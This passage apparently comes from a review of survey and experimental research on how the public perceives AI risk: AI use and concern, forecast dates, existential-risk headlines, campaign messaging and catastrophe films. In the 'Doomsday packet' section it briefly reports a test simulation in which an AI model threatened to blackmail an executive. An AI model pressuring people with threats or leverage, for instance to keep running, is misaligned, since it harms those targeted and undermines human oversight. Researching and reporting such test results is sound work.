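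However, Gallup also found gaps between users and non-users of much simpler products. People who used virtual assistants such as Alexa were 27 percentage points more likely than those who didn't to think that AI would benefit humans. For smart devices, such as robotic vacuum cleaners, the gap was about 20 points. Using a robotic vacuum cleaner teaches people little about AGI, so these gaps probably arise because people who like new technology both buy more of it and think better of AI.

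The differences are even larger among young people. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) asked more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29 how AI made them feel.

| Feeling | Daily users | People who never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | 28% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% |

Gallup (2025) found that people who had used five or six AI-enabled products in the past week were more positive than others about AI's effect on medical treatment but more negative about its effect on misinformation, which 75% of these users expected AI to make worse. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users had a low opinion of generative AI's capabilities and impact, while users overwhelmingly had a high opinion of both. But non-users were only 6.5% of the sample, so this comparison deserves little weight.

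Gottfried and colleagues compared people by how much they had heard about AI, which is not the same as using it. Of those who had heard a lot, 29% expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. In both groups, 31% expected a negative effect. Those who had heard a lot were also less often unsure.

One question in the same survey comes close to measuring whether people think powerful AI is approaching. Between 61% and 65% of each age group said that AI was advancing too quickly, even though 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots and only 23% of those aged 65 and over did. If using AI strongly affected how fast people think it is advancing, these answers should differ more between age groups, unless something else about age cancels the effect.

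The closest evidence on whether using AI tools changes when people expect advanced AI to arrive comes from Fors Connolly and colleagues. They found a weak link between higher self-rated knowledge of AI and forecasts of later dates, but this link may have nothing to do with using AI tools.

Even if using AI tools did make advanced AI seem nearer, people might not worry more. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 people in Germany to rate statements about what AI might do in the next decade. Across the 71 statements, perceived risks and benefits explained 96.4% of the variation in how positively people rated each development, and how likely they thought it was had no significant relationship with the rating. Part of that 96.4% comes from overlap between the questions, since people will usually give a positive rating to a development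 they call useful. The analysis also compares statements rather than people, but it gives no sign that people see a development more negatively because they expect it.

Research on older kinds of automation had already suggested that familiarity does not always build trust. For example, people who knew more about AI were more willing to support self-driving vehicles, but not autonomous weapons.

### Young Americans since 2021

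Concern about AI has risen among young adults, who should be among the most reassured if using AI reassures people. In 2021, 31% of American adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. McClain and Park report that the share had risen to 55% by June 2026, the first majority the Pew Research Center has recorded in this age group. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%.

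These young adults use AI a great deal. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 33% of them had used ChatGPT in 2023 and 61% had in 2026. In February 2026, 31% used a chatbot every day, similar to the 34% of people in their thirties and forties who did.

Comparing all the age groups makes it harder to connect use with concern in either direction.

| Age | Used ChatGPT, 2023 | Used ChatGPT, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2023 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
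|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 33% | 61% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 21% | 55% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 13% | 37% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 4% | 19% | 61% | 59% |

Use rose by 15 to 34 points in every age group. Concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults, fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64, and barely changed in the other two groups. Using AI could therefore appear to make people more worried or less worried, depending on which age group is examined. Pew changed the wording of its ChatGPT question in 2026, which may have slightly affected the size of the increases.

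Concern rose most between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, by 13 to 16 points in every age group. Among people aged 65 and over, it rose from 45% to 61%, yet only 4% of them had used ChatGPT by 2023. Something other than their own use must have caused the rise, most likely what they heard about ChatGPT.

Young people's views of AI also seem to have changed for reasons other than how much they use it. Gallup's research with Bentley University found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In the survey behind *The AI Paradox*, 14- to 29-year-olds used AI about as much in 2026 as in 2025, but the share who were excited about it fell by 14 points and the share who were angry rose by 9. Daily users were 18 points less likely to be excited than a year earlier, though no more anxious or angry.

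Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, thinks the anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers. He points out in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that the oldest members of the generation are the angriest. They are also the most likely to be looking for a first proper job. Using AI could still matter in a different way, by showing people a gradual harm. Eight in ten of the young people Gallup surveyed thought AI tools designed to complete tasks faster were likely to make learning harder. They may have noticed this in their own studies or heard it from their teachers.

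None of these questions mentions catastrophe. A student can be more concerned than excited about AI because she expects it to take the job she is training for, yet have no opinion about human extinction.

### People who like AI choose to use it

Pew asked people who don't use chatbots why not, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason. Concerns about privacy and accuracy came next. Their opinions about AI therefore help explain why they don't use it, and a survey comparing them with users will find a difference even if using a chatbot doesn't change anyone's opinions.

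People's existing attitudes to AI can create a large difference in worry between users and non-users. Suppose that 50 people like AI and 50 dislike it. Of those who like it, 80% use it and 20% are worried about it. Of those who dislike it, 20% use it and 70% are worried. If using AI has no effect on worry, the 50 users are 40 people who like AI, 8 of them worried, and 10 who dislike it, 7 of them worried, so 30% of users are worried. The same calculation gives 60% for non-users. In Gallup's survey of young people, 28% of daily users and 60% of non-users were anxious, so people's choice of whether to use AI could in principle produce the whole gap.

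Other circumstances can affect both use and opinion. Gottfried and colleagues found that upper-income adults were more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots (66% vs. 41%) and to expect AI to affect them positively (34% vs. 17%). People with more money may feel safer whether or not they use a chatbot. Gallup found that schoolchildren use AI much more when their parents do, and these children may pick up their parents' opinions too.

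Worry about AI can also lead people to use it. A translator who fears that AI will replace her may start using it to keep pace, and she would then appear in a survey as a worried user. Statisticians can adjust for age, income and education, but to account for this they would also need to know what each person thought of AI before first using it, and most surveys don't record that.

### Following the same people, and assigning use

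*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows a panel of 114 people, questioned repeatedly over more than a year. Their average score for positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their score for negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17, while they reported becoming more dependent on AI. The fall in negative attitudes was about half the standard deviation of the individual changes, so it was fairly consistent from person to person.

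As the 114 participants relied on AI more, both their positive and negative attitudes toward it weakened, as one would expect if AI were becoming ordinary to them. This also suggests how a gradual harm could escape notice. But they all lived through the same year of news, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how their attitudes would have changed if they had used AI less. Negative attitudes also rose slightly between the first two rounds of questions before falling, so a study that ended after the second round would have found an increase.

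Experimenters can avoid self-selection by deciding who uses AI. In 2023, MIT economists Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and randomly allowed half of them to use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that was 18% better. They also became more concerned and more excited about AI, though only temporarily.

This is the best evidence that using AI can raise concern. Like the accountant with the ten-minute reconciliation, participants saw a machine do part of their own job well, and their feelings about it became stronger. The effect may have faded because the novelty wore off, even though these participants were twice as likely as the others to report using ChatGPT in their real jobs afterwards. Or the others may have developed similar feelings, since ChatGPT was in the news and anyone could try it. Noy and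 Zhang mainly studied productivity, and concern about AI at work is very different from a belief about when AGI will arrive. Their experiment would also be hard to repeat, because few professionals today would be trying a chatbot for the first time.

Later experiments have assigned AI use for much longer, but they have no group that doesn't use AI, so they can't compare use with non-use. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to one of three kinds of daily task. Only 981 people finished, and those who disliked the experience were presumably more likely to drop out, so self-selection may still bias the results.

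*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day trial with the same combination of topics and voices. Choice mattered, as the title says, but the trial shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen to talk about personal matters. The researchers asked participants before and after the trial whether they would turn to an AI or a human to discuss personal issues. One more question on each questionnaire could have shown whether a month of daily use makes AGI seem nearer.

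*DeliberationBench* (2026) tested whether discussing policy proposals with an AI model changed participants' views. Half of the twelve topics were about how people interact with chatbots, and the researchers thought that merely talking to one might shift opinions, so they had the control group chat with the model about travel. This design is sensible for studying persuasion, but it cannot measure the effect of using a chatbot because both groups used one. Measuring that effect requires a control group that does not talk to a chatbot.

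Workplaces could provide good evidence because employers often decide when staff get a new tool. For example, a company might give an AI tool to half its offices in spring and the rest in autumn. If the share of staff who worry about advanced AI rises from 40% to 50% in the spring offices and from 40% to 46% in the offices still waiting, the tool probably accounts for about 4 points of the 10-point rise, and news and other things that affected everyone account for the other 6.

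Studies that measure worry about advanced AI, or how near it seems, before and after people start using AI tools are lacking. Pollsters have surveyed people only once, as in the Gallup poll described by Carrier Management (2026). About four in ten workers said that their organisation had adopted AI, and about two-thirds of those said it had improved their own productivity, but the poll can't show what they thought beforehand. Gallup also found that employees in organisations with AI were more likely to expect to lose their jobs. Most of them had not made the decision to adopt it, so it is less likely that their own attitudes led to the adoption. But employers may adopt AI first where it can do more of the work, so these employees may have had more reason to worry from the start.

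### Floods and concern about climate change

Climate researchers have studied direct experience for longer. In 2011, Spence and colleagues used their British survey to compare people who reported experiencing flooding with those who did not. Those who did were more concerned about climate change, less uncertain about it, more confident that their own actions would make a difference, and more willing to save energy.

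Other results are weaker. Lorraine Whitmarsh found in 2008 that flood victims in the south of England differed very little from other people in how they understood and responded to climate change. In 2016, David Konisky and colleagues matched several years of American opinion surveys with official records of storms, floods and heat. They found a modest relationship between extreme weather and concern about climate change, and only for recent events.

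What people already believe also affects what they think they have experienced. Teresa Myers and colleagues surveyed the same Americans in 2008 and 2011. People who thought they had personally experienced global warming became more certain it was happening, and people who were already certain became more likely to say they had experienced it. The first effect appeared mainly among people who were not very engaged with the subject, and the second mainly among those who were.

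People could easily interpret their experiences with AI in ways that fit what they already believe. When a chatbot invents a legal case, a person who already fears AI may see a system that its makers can't control, while a person who thinks the fears are silly may see a system too stupid to be dangerous. Using AI is most likely to change the views of people without a firm opinion.

A flood is a small example of the harm that climate scientists predict, whereas most people's experience of AI is of something useful. Using a chatbot shows people what AI can do, but not what a catastrophe would be like. If floods have only a modest effect on concern about climate change, an afternoon with a helpful chatbot is unlikely to have a large effect on fear of extinction. It could still have a large effect on when people expect AGI, because that is a belief about what AI can do.

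### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test both predictions by recruiting people who rarely or never use AI and randomly assigning some of them to use it for several weeks while the others wait. Before and after, they would need to ask everyone when they expect AGI, how near it feels, how likely they think a catastrophe is and how worried they are. If the users then expected AGI sooner than the others did but were no more worried, using AI would have made AGI seem nearer without making it more frightening.

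The researchers would also need to define AGI, since someone who takes it to mean a machine that can hold a conversation may decide after a week with a chatbot that it has already arrived. They should vary the tasks too, because a person who sees an AI agent finish a day's work may learn something different from a person who asks for recipes. A third group could work on problems that the system usually gets wrong. Without this variation, opposite effects on users who were impressed by the tool and users who caught its mistakes could cancel out in the average.

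The study would have to be fairly large. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD with 80% power takes about 390 people in each of two equal groups. If only 39% finished, as in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,000 people, and more if they varied the tasks. They should also survey participants again some months later, because the concern that Noy and Zhang found did not last.

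Recruiting non-users may be the hardest part of such a study. About seven in ten Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew they were unlikely to start within a year, and 40% said it was not at all likely. Those who agreed to take part would be the non-users most open to AI, so the results might not apply to the rest.

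## Experiments that change the date, place or victims in descriptions of AI risk

Researchers can more easily randomise what people read about AI than whether they use it. They can give one group a near date for a dangerous development and another group a distant one, then ask both how worried they are. Few have done so, and the most direct test was about jobs rather than human survival.

### Changing the date

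In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different year for this: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's. They rated their confidence in those estimates, their worry about job loss and their support for several policies.

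According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's article, which appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of any policy. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own.

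This result is evidence against discounting, which predicts that the 2026 text would cause the most worry and the 2060 text the least. The three dates were about 2, 6 and 36 years away. A loss on those dates would keep about 94%, 84% and 35% of its weight under exponential discounting at 3% a year, and 67%, 40% and 10% under hyperbolic discounting with a k of 0.25 a year.

The experiment doesn't show that distant dates are more frightening than near ones. If the groups were of equal size, each had 610 people, and a difference between two of them had to reach about 0.11 SD to be statistically significant. If the 2060, 2030 and 2026 texts had raised worry by 0.14, 0.09 and 0.07 SD, for example, only the first effect would be significant, but the 0.07 SD gap between the first and the last could easily be due to chance. All three texts may have had the same small effect. The experiment does make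 a sizeable advantage for near dates unlikely, because a difference of 0.2 SD would very probably have shown up in groups this large.

Most participants also had little personal reason to fear losing their job in 2060, because anyone over about 31 in 2024 will have reached 67 by then. If the 2060 text made them more worried, they may have been thinking of their children, or the text may have reminded them that AI could take jobs, which any text on the subject could do, whatever date it gave.

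Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a forecast for 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. Readers who thought it absurd that AI could replace nurses by 2026 may have dismissed the rest of the text. This is a guess, since Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they did not test how credible the forecasts seemed.

They also call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", because the texts barely changed people's estimates of when job losses would happen. The texts therefore seem not to have made the danger feel nearer. The experiment is good evidence that telling people a near date does little to raise concern, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if they believed the date.

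Each participant read only one short text, which may have been too little to change these beliefs after years of news and experience at work.

The result may not hold in late 2026. People fear for their own jobs more than they did in 2024, and many more have watched AI do part of their work, so a two-year forecast might now seem more believable. However, 2026 is nearly over and AI has not replaced most teachers or nurses, which could make people trust near dates less. Repeating the experiment with 2028, 2032 and 2062 would keep the dates roughly as far in the future as they were in the original. If the near dates then raised worry, disbelief in the near dates would become a better explanation of the 2024 result. No published version of the experiment seems to use dates for human extinction.

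### Present harms and future catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of AI wiping out humanity diverts attention from harms already under way. News reports described these University of Zurich experiments as measuring worry. Hoes and Gilardi ran all three in 2024 with participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

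Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style.

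All participants in the third experiment rated whether AI could cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within the next ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The first two experiments each used some of these ratings. The table gives the estimated effect of seeing the existential headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

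| What people rated | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and even if all were false, three or four would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance.

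Reading five headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point, equivalent to 6 or 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The best climate intervention tested in 63 countries raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points, though that belief had much less room to rise. When people in the third experiment rated AI's capability from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after the correction.

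The existential headlines did not consistently make people take present harms less seriously. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third. This is some evidence against the finite pool of worry hypothesis, at least for worries about different AI harms.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms simply untrue. These experiments give less support to the stronger idea in its title, that concern about one AI harm usually goes with concern about others. The existential headlines significantly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms in the first experiment, but not in the third.

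Participants rated existential risks well below immediate ones on both capability and likelihood. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi summarises this by saying that people are "much more worried about present risks", but none of the three ratings measured worry. The two kinds of risk scored about the same on impact, the rating closest to how bad an outcome would be. This is strange, since human extinction ought to be far more significant than biased decisions. Some participants may have been picturing something milder than extinction.

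The ten-year limit in the likelihood question may explain part of the gap, because someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 should have given it a low rating. The capability question had no deadline and also produced a gap, so expected dates can't be the whole explanation. Present harms are also better documented, more familiar and less extreme than extinction, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of time.

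Hoes and Gilardi's article gives estimates only for the existential headlines, so it does not show whether reading about bias or job losses makes people take extinction more seriously. Campaigners who talk about present harms would most like to know this.

### Longer texts and a public lecture

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI systems in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", changes people's views of AI. They gave participants much more to read than a few headlines and found little or no immediate effect.

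To check that a single reading session could change anyone's views, the researchers gave another group what they called the Doomsday packet. It contained excerpts from a report on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of the dangers, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. The packet was seven or eight pages long, and 97 readers passed a comprehension test on it. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading. The last column of the table is an average calculated from the published results of the four groups that read neutral articles.

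| Outcome (five-point scales) | Doomsday readers, before | Doomsday readers, after | Change | Average change, other readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Testing can make AI safer | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors to test whether Doomsday readers' views changed. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are if views changed with how probable they are if views did not. The factor was about 147,000 for views on AI's effect on society and 37 for views on safety testing, both strong evidence of change. The evidence on loss of control was inconclusive. Views on whether AI would replace human workers did not change.

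The result for loss of control is probably misleading, because the researchers used different statements before and after the reading. The earlier set included the statement that humans may become overly reliant on AI for important decisions, while the later set included one that is harder to agree with, that humans may no longer be able to turn off advanced systems. Agreement fell in all five groups, but by much less among the Doomsday readers. They ended up more inclined to expect a loss of control than people who had read neutral articles. The researchers did not test this difference, and the neutral articles may have reassured people a little.

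Reading the packet changed some people's views within an hour, but this didn't test the effect of psychological distance. According to one excerpt, AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons", while the blackmail simulation had already happened. Readers could have been reacting to how near the danger seemed, to Hinton's authority or to the thought of being blackmailed by a chatbot.

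The audience's median estimate of risk rose from 50% to 70% at a Harvard book talk, but the talk changed their views less than that rise suggests. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk in March 2026 on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on AI that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments for another 35 from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard.

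In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares asked participants to choose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in large jumps. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 (61%) chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

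The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their minds most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Field gave AI experts short readings on AI safety and saw a slight rise in concern, too weak to show that the readings had any effect.

This self-selected audience started far above the median of 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. There was no control group. Outside news can't explain a change over about an hour, but social pressure might, because people who had just listened to Soares may have felt that they ought to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they left early because they were unimpressed, the average change among everyone who came was smaller. Soares also helped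 one other person analyse the results of his own talk. A second survey some weeks later would show how much of the change lasted.

The question gave no date, and nobody asked the audience when they expected a catastrophe or how near it felt. The event shows that a talk can make some people think extinction is more likely. Persuasion is the simpler description of this change, though construal-level theorists would count it as a reduction in distance.

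### Changing the place or the victims

No published experiment seems to have varied whether the same AI harm happens in the reader's own area or far away, or whether its victims resemble the reader. An experiment on place would work better with a regional disaster, such as an AI system shutting down one area's power grid, than with extinction.

Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, came closest to changing the victims. They surveyed a representative sample of American workers and told some of them how likely people in their own occupation were to lose their jobs to automation. This changed how much taxation and government support those workers wanted. They also said they were more likely to join a union, but they were no more likely to plan to retrain or switch occupation. The paper was published in December 2022, so the workers had answered before ChatGPT came out.

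Menon and Zhang found no effect on policy preferences. Information about a person's own occupation may therefore matter more than a general forecast, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Golin and Rauh's information brought the danger closer, but it also gave workers new facts about the size of their risk. A bookkeeper who thought her risk was 10% and learns that it is 40% has reason to change her views even if she cares no more about bookkeepers than about anyone else. In line with this, most of the effect came from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought.

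A cleaner test would keep the probability the same for every reader. For example, all could be told that an occupation faces a 30% risk, with half reading about their own occupation and half about one they have never considered. The descriptions would have to be equally detailed, which is difficult with personalised stories such as those of Ashkinaze and colleagues.

### The case for concrete messages

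Some campaigners have concluded they should talk about near harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations, recommend starting with harms people already recognise, such as threats to jobs and children, rather than warnings of extinction. They hope the resulting public pressure will produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

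The main evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This technique, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can rate everything as important.

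Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth out of six.

The ranking is useful to someone who has room for only one message, but it can't show that any message works. A respondent who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages and one who would ignore them all will give the same answers if both find jobs more compelling than extinction. There was no control group, and nobody measured whether people became more concerned or did anything. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines show that a message can rank below others and still change people's views.

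Trippenbach and colleagues also rely on internet search data. Few people searched for "AI extinction" after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk in 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" surged in August 2025, when the press reported the death of a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. But people search for what is in the news, and a specific death that led to a lawsuit is more newsworthy than a general warning. The researchers call the search data illustrative.

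The researchers explain the weakness of extinction messages partly by the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. Some of their results don't fit this explanation well. People without children ranked the messages about children second, and respondents aged 65 and over with adult children were among the most responsive to the messages about jobs, although many of them must have retired. These people seem to have been moved by harm to others. The messages about jobs and children may have worked better because the harms are familiar and easy to believe, or because people care about those who would suffer them.

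Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message. The experiments show little sign of this. After reading about extinction, people thought AI more capable of causing it, and the Doomsday readers became more negative about AI. However, these were paid participants who had to read the texts, which they might have scrolled past at home. Trippenbach and colleagues say they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms operate for AI.

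Their argument about priorities is better supported. Concern is already common but salience is low, so it seems reasonable for a campaign to start with harms that people can see in their own lives.

Even if a campaign raises concern about jobs, that concern may not turn into concern about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate factors, meaning that people's ratings of risks of the same kind were more closely related than their ratings of risks of different kinds. Someone can be very worried about losing their job to an AI system because they expect it to work reliably and do what their employer wants. That worry gives them no reason to become more afraid that the system will escape human control.

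Trippenbach and colleagues answer part of this objection. Under their plan, people can demand laws that help prevent catastrophe without worrying about catastrophe itself. They suggest that suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. An audit body set up to check whether chatbots encourage self-harm could later check whether they help people make weapons. Separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually combined into environmental policy in a similar way. They warn that a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots, which could satisfy the public without making powerful systems any safer.

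The plan depends heavily on which near harm people act on. The usual remedies for job losses are retraining, income support and limits on automation, and the first two would do nothing to stop a dangerous system from being built. The messages about children scored a little lower but lead more naturally to safety testing. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected their own risk with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

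Researchers could test this indirect route by randomly assigning people to read about AI and jobs, chatbots and children, human extinction, or an unrelated subject. They could then ask how concerned people were about catastrophe and invite them to send a real message to a legislator about compulsory safety tests. If more people sent messages after reading about children than after reading about extinction, campaigners would have good evidence for the indirect route, even if nobody who read about children had become more afraid of extinction.

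## Studies of films, fiction and personalised stories about catastrophes

Most of the texts in those experiments gave facts or forecasts about AI, and few were long. A film can hold people's attention for two hours and make them care about its characters. Researchers have measured how audiences responded to two famous films about catastrophe, one on nuclear war and one on climate change. More recently, they have tested stories in which the reader is the main character.

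### Why a story might do what a forecast cannot

Psychologists call absorption in a story narrative transportation. A transported reader pictures the events, responds to them emotionally and stops noticing their surroundings. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, suggested several ways this could change people's beliefs. Absorbed readers are less likely to argue with what the story implies. They may come to care about a character and adopt some of that character's beliefs. The story may also feel more like something they have lived through. This last possibility matters most for a catastrophe that has never happened, because people can't learn about it from experience.

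Green and Brock measured transportation, or absorption in a story, with 15 statements, such as "I could picture myself in the scene of the events described in the narrative". Most of their experiments used a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs more consistent with the story and noticed fewer false notes in it.

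People may become absorbed in a story because they agree with it, so these links don't show that absorption changes beliefs. Green and Brock's fourth experiment, with 258 people, is better evidence. They gave some participants reading instructions that made them less absorbed, and those participants' beliefs then matched the story less closely. Presenting a story as fact or as fiction generally made no difference.

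If the same is true of AI, an invented account of an AI takeover might change beliefs as much as a factual report. But readers already know that murders happen. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a later study of 152 students, found that readers who were more absorbed also considered the story more realistic. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is absurd may never become absorbed in a story about one.

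### The Day After and nuclear war

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched it. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) compares the effects people expected the film to have with what happened.

Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, which would have halted the build-up of nuclear weapons, organised viewing parties and expected the film to win them supporters. Conservatives who favoured a large arsenal as a deterrent expected it to cause "ignorant public hysteria", as the publisher of *National Review* put it. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group opposed to nuclear weapons, kept the next day free to help distressed viewers.

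Neither side was right. The hotlines for upset viewers were mostly quiet. A George Washington University poll found the same level of support for the freeze movement after the broadcast as before. Another poll, reported in *Time*, found that support for President Reagan's nuclear policies had risen and more people thought nuclear war was unlikely. Support for a freeze had little room to grow, however, because polls in 1982 had already put it as high as eight in ten.

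These polls mostly asked about government policy. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households about their own expectations and intentions two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. The answers changed substantially. Nuclear war had become more salient, and people thought they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. They also felt less able to help prevent a war through their own political actions, yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities. This last change was larger among people who had watched the film.

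Many of the other changes were as common among people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak think that the publicity and controversy affected everyone. If so, comparing viewers with non-viewers would underestimate the film's total effect. But other news could also have caused changes across the whole sample. The film appeared during a tense period of the Cold War, less than three months after the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner.

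The film also shows why a frightening story may not change which policy people support. In a discussion broadcast straight afterwards, Secretary of State George Shultz agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that American policy had been based on this view for decades. Freeze campaigners drew the opposite conclusion from the same film. A person horrified by a story about an AI takeover could likewise decide that everyone should stop building such systems, or that their own country must build them first.

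Polls could also miss an effect on a few powerful viewers. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film had left him "greatly depressed". Overpeck sees no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy, although he did order faster research into missile defence.

### The Day After Tomorrow and climate change

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an Atlantic Ocean current and abruptly causes a new ice age. The film made climate change sudden, visible and personal, so it comes close to a very large test of proximising.

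Anthony Leiserowitz, who now directs a Yale programme on climate communication, surveyed Americans a week before the film *The Day After Tomorrow* opened, then three weeks and four months after. In a later account of the study, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, he reports that 83% of those who saw the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who didn't. Viewers were also more worried, more supportive of climate policy and more likely to believe that warming could cause an ice age. He concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale".

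The comparison can't support such a firm conclusion, because worried people may be more likely to choose a film about climate change. Suppose the film changed nobody's mind and 73% of Americans were concerned before it opened. If 11% of the concerned and 6% of the unconcerned bought a ticket, 83% of the audience and 72% of everyone else would be concerned, as in the survey. Leiserowitz controlled for demographic and political differences, which should reduce this problem, but people of the same age, education and politics can still differ in how much they worried about the climate before the film.

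Only about 10% of Americans saw the film. Even if it caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised national concern by about one percentage point, apart from any effect of the publicity.

A British study, *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006), avoided this problem by questioning the same people twice. The researchers gave filmgoers in Norwich a questionnaire after they bought a ticket and an almost identical one as they left. Of the 404 people who began, 301 completed both. Most had come because they liked the trailer, and only 5% mentioned an interest in climate or environmental films.

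| What people rated | Before the film | After the film | Change in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about climate change (1 to 5) | 4.20 | 4.39 | 0.23 |
| Likelihood of experiencing climate change in their own lifetime (1 to 8) | 5.55 | 5.32 | −0.13 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and SDs. About 26% of the audience became more concerned, 12% became less concerned and 61% gave the same answer both times.

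So people became slightly more concerned about climate change while thinking it slightly less likely to affect them. A simple distance account would predict less concern, because a less likely danger is more distant. The result fits the view of Loewenstein and colleagues that vivid images can raise worry without raising people's estimate of the risk. Both changes were small, though, and there was no comparison group. Some people may have reported more concern because they could guess what the researchers were interested in, although this would not explain why they thought climate change less likely to affect them.

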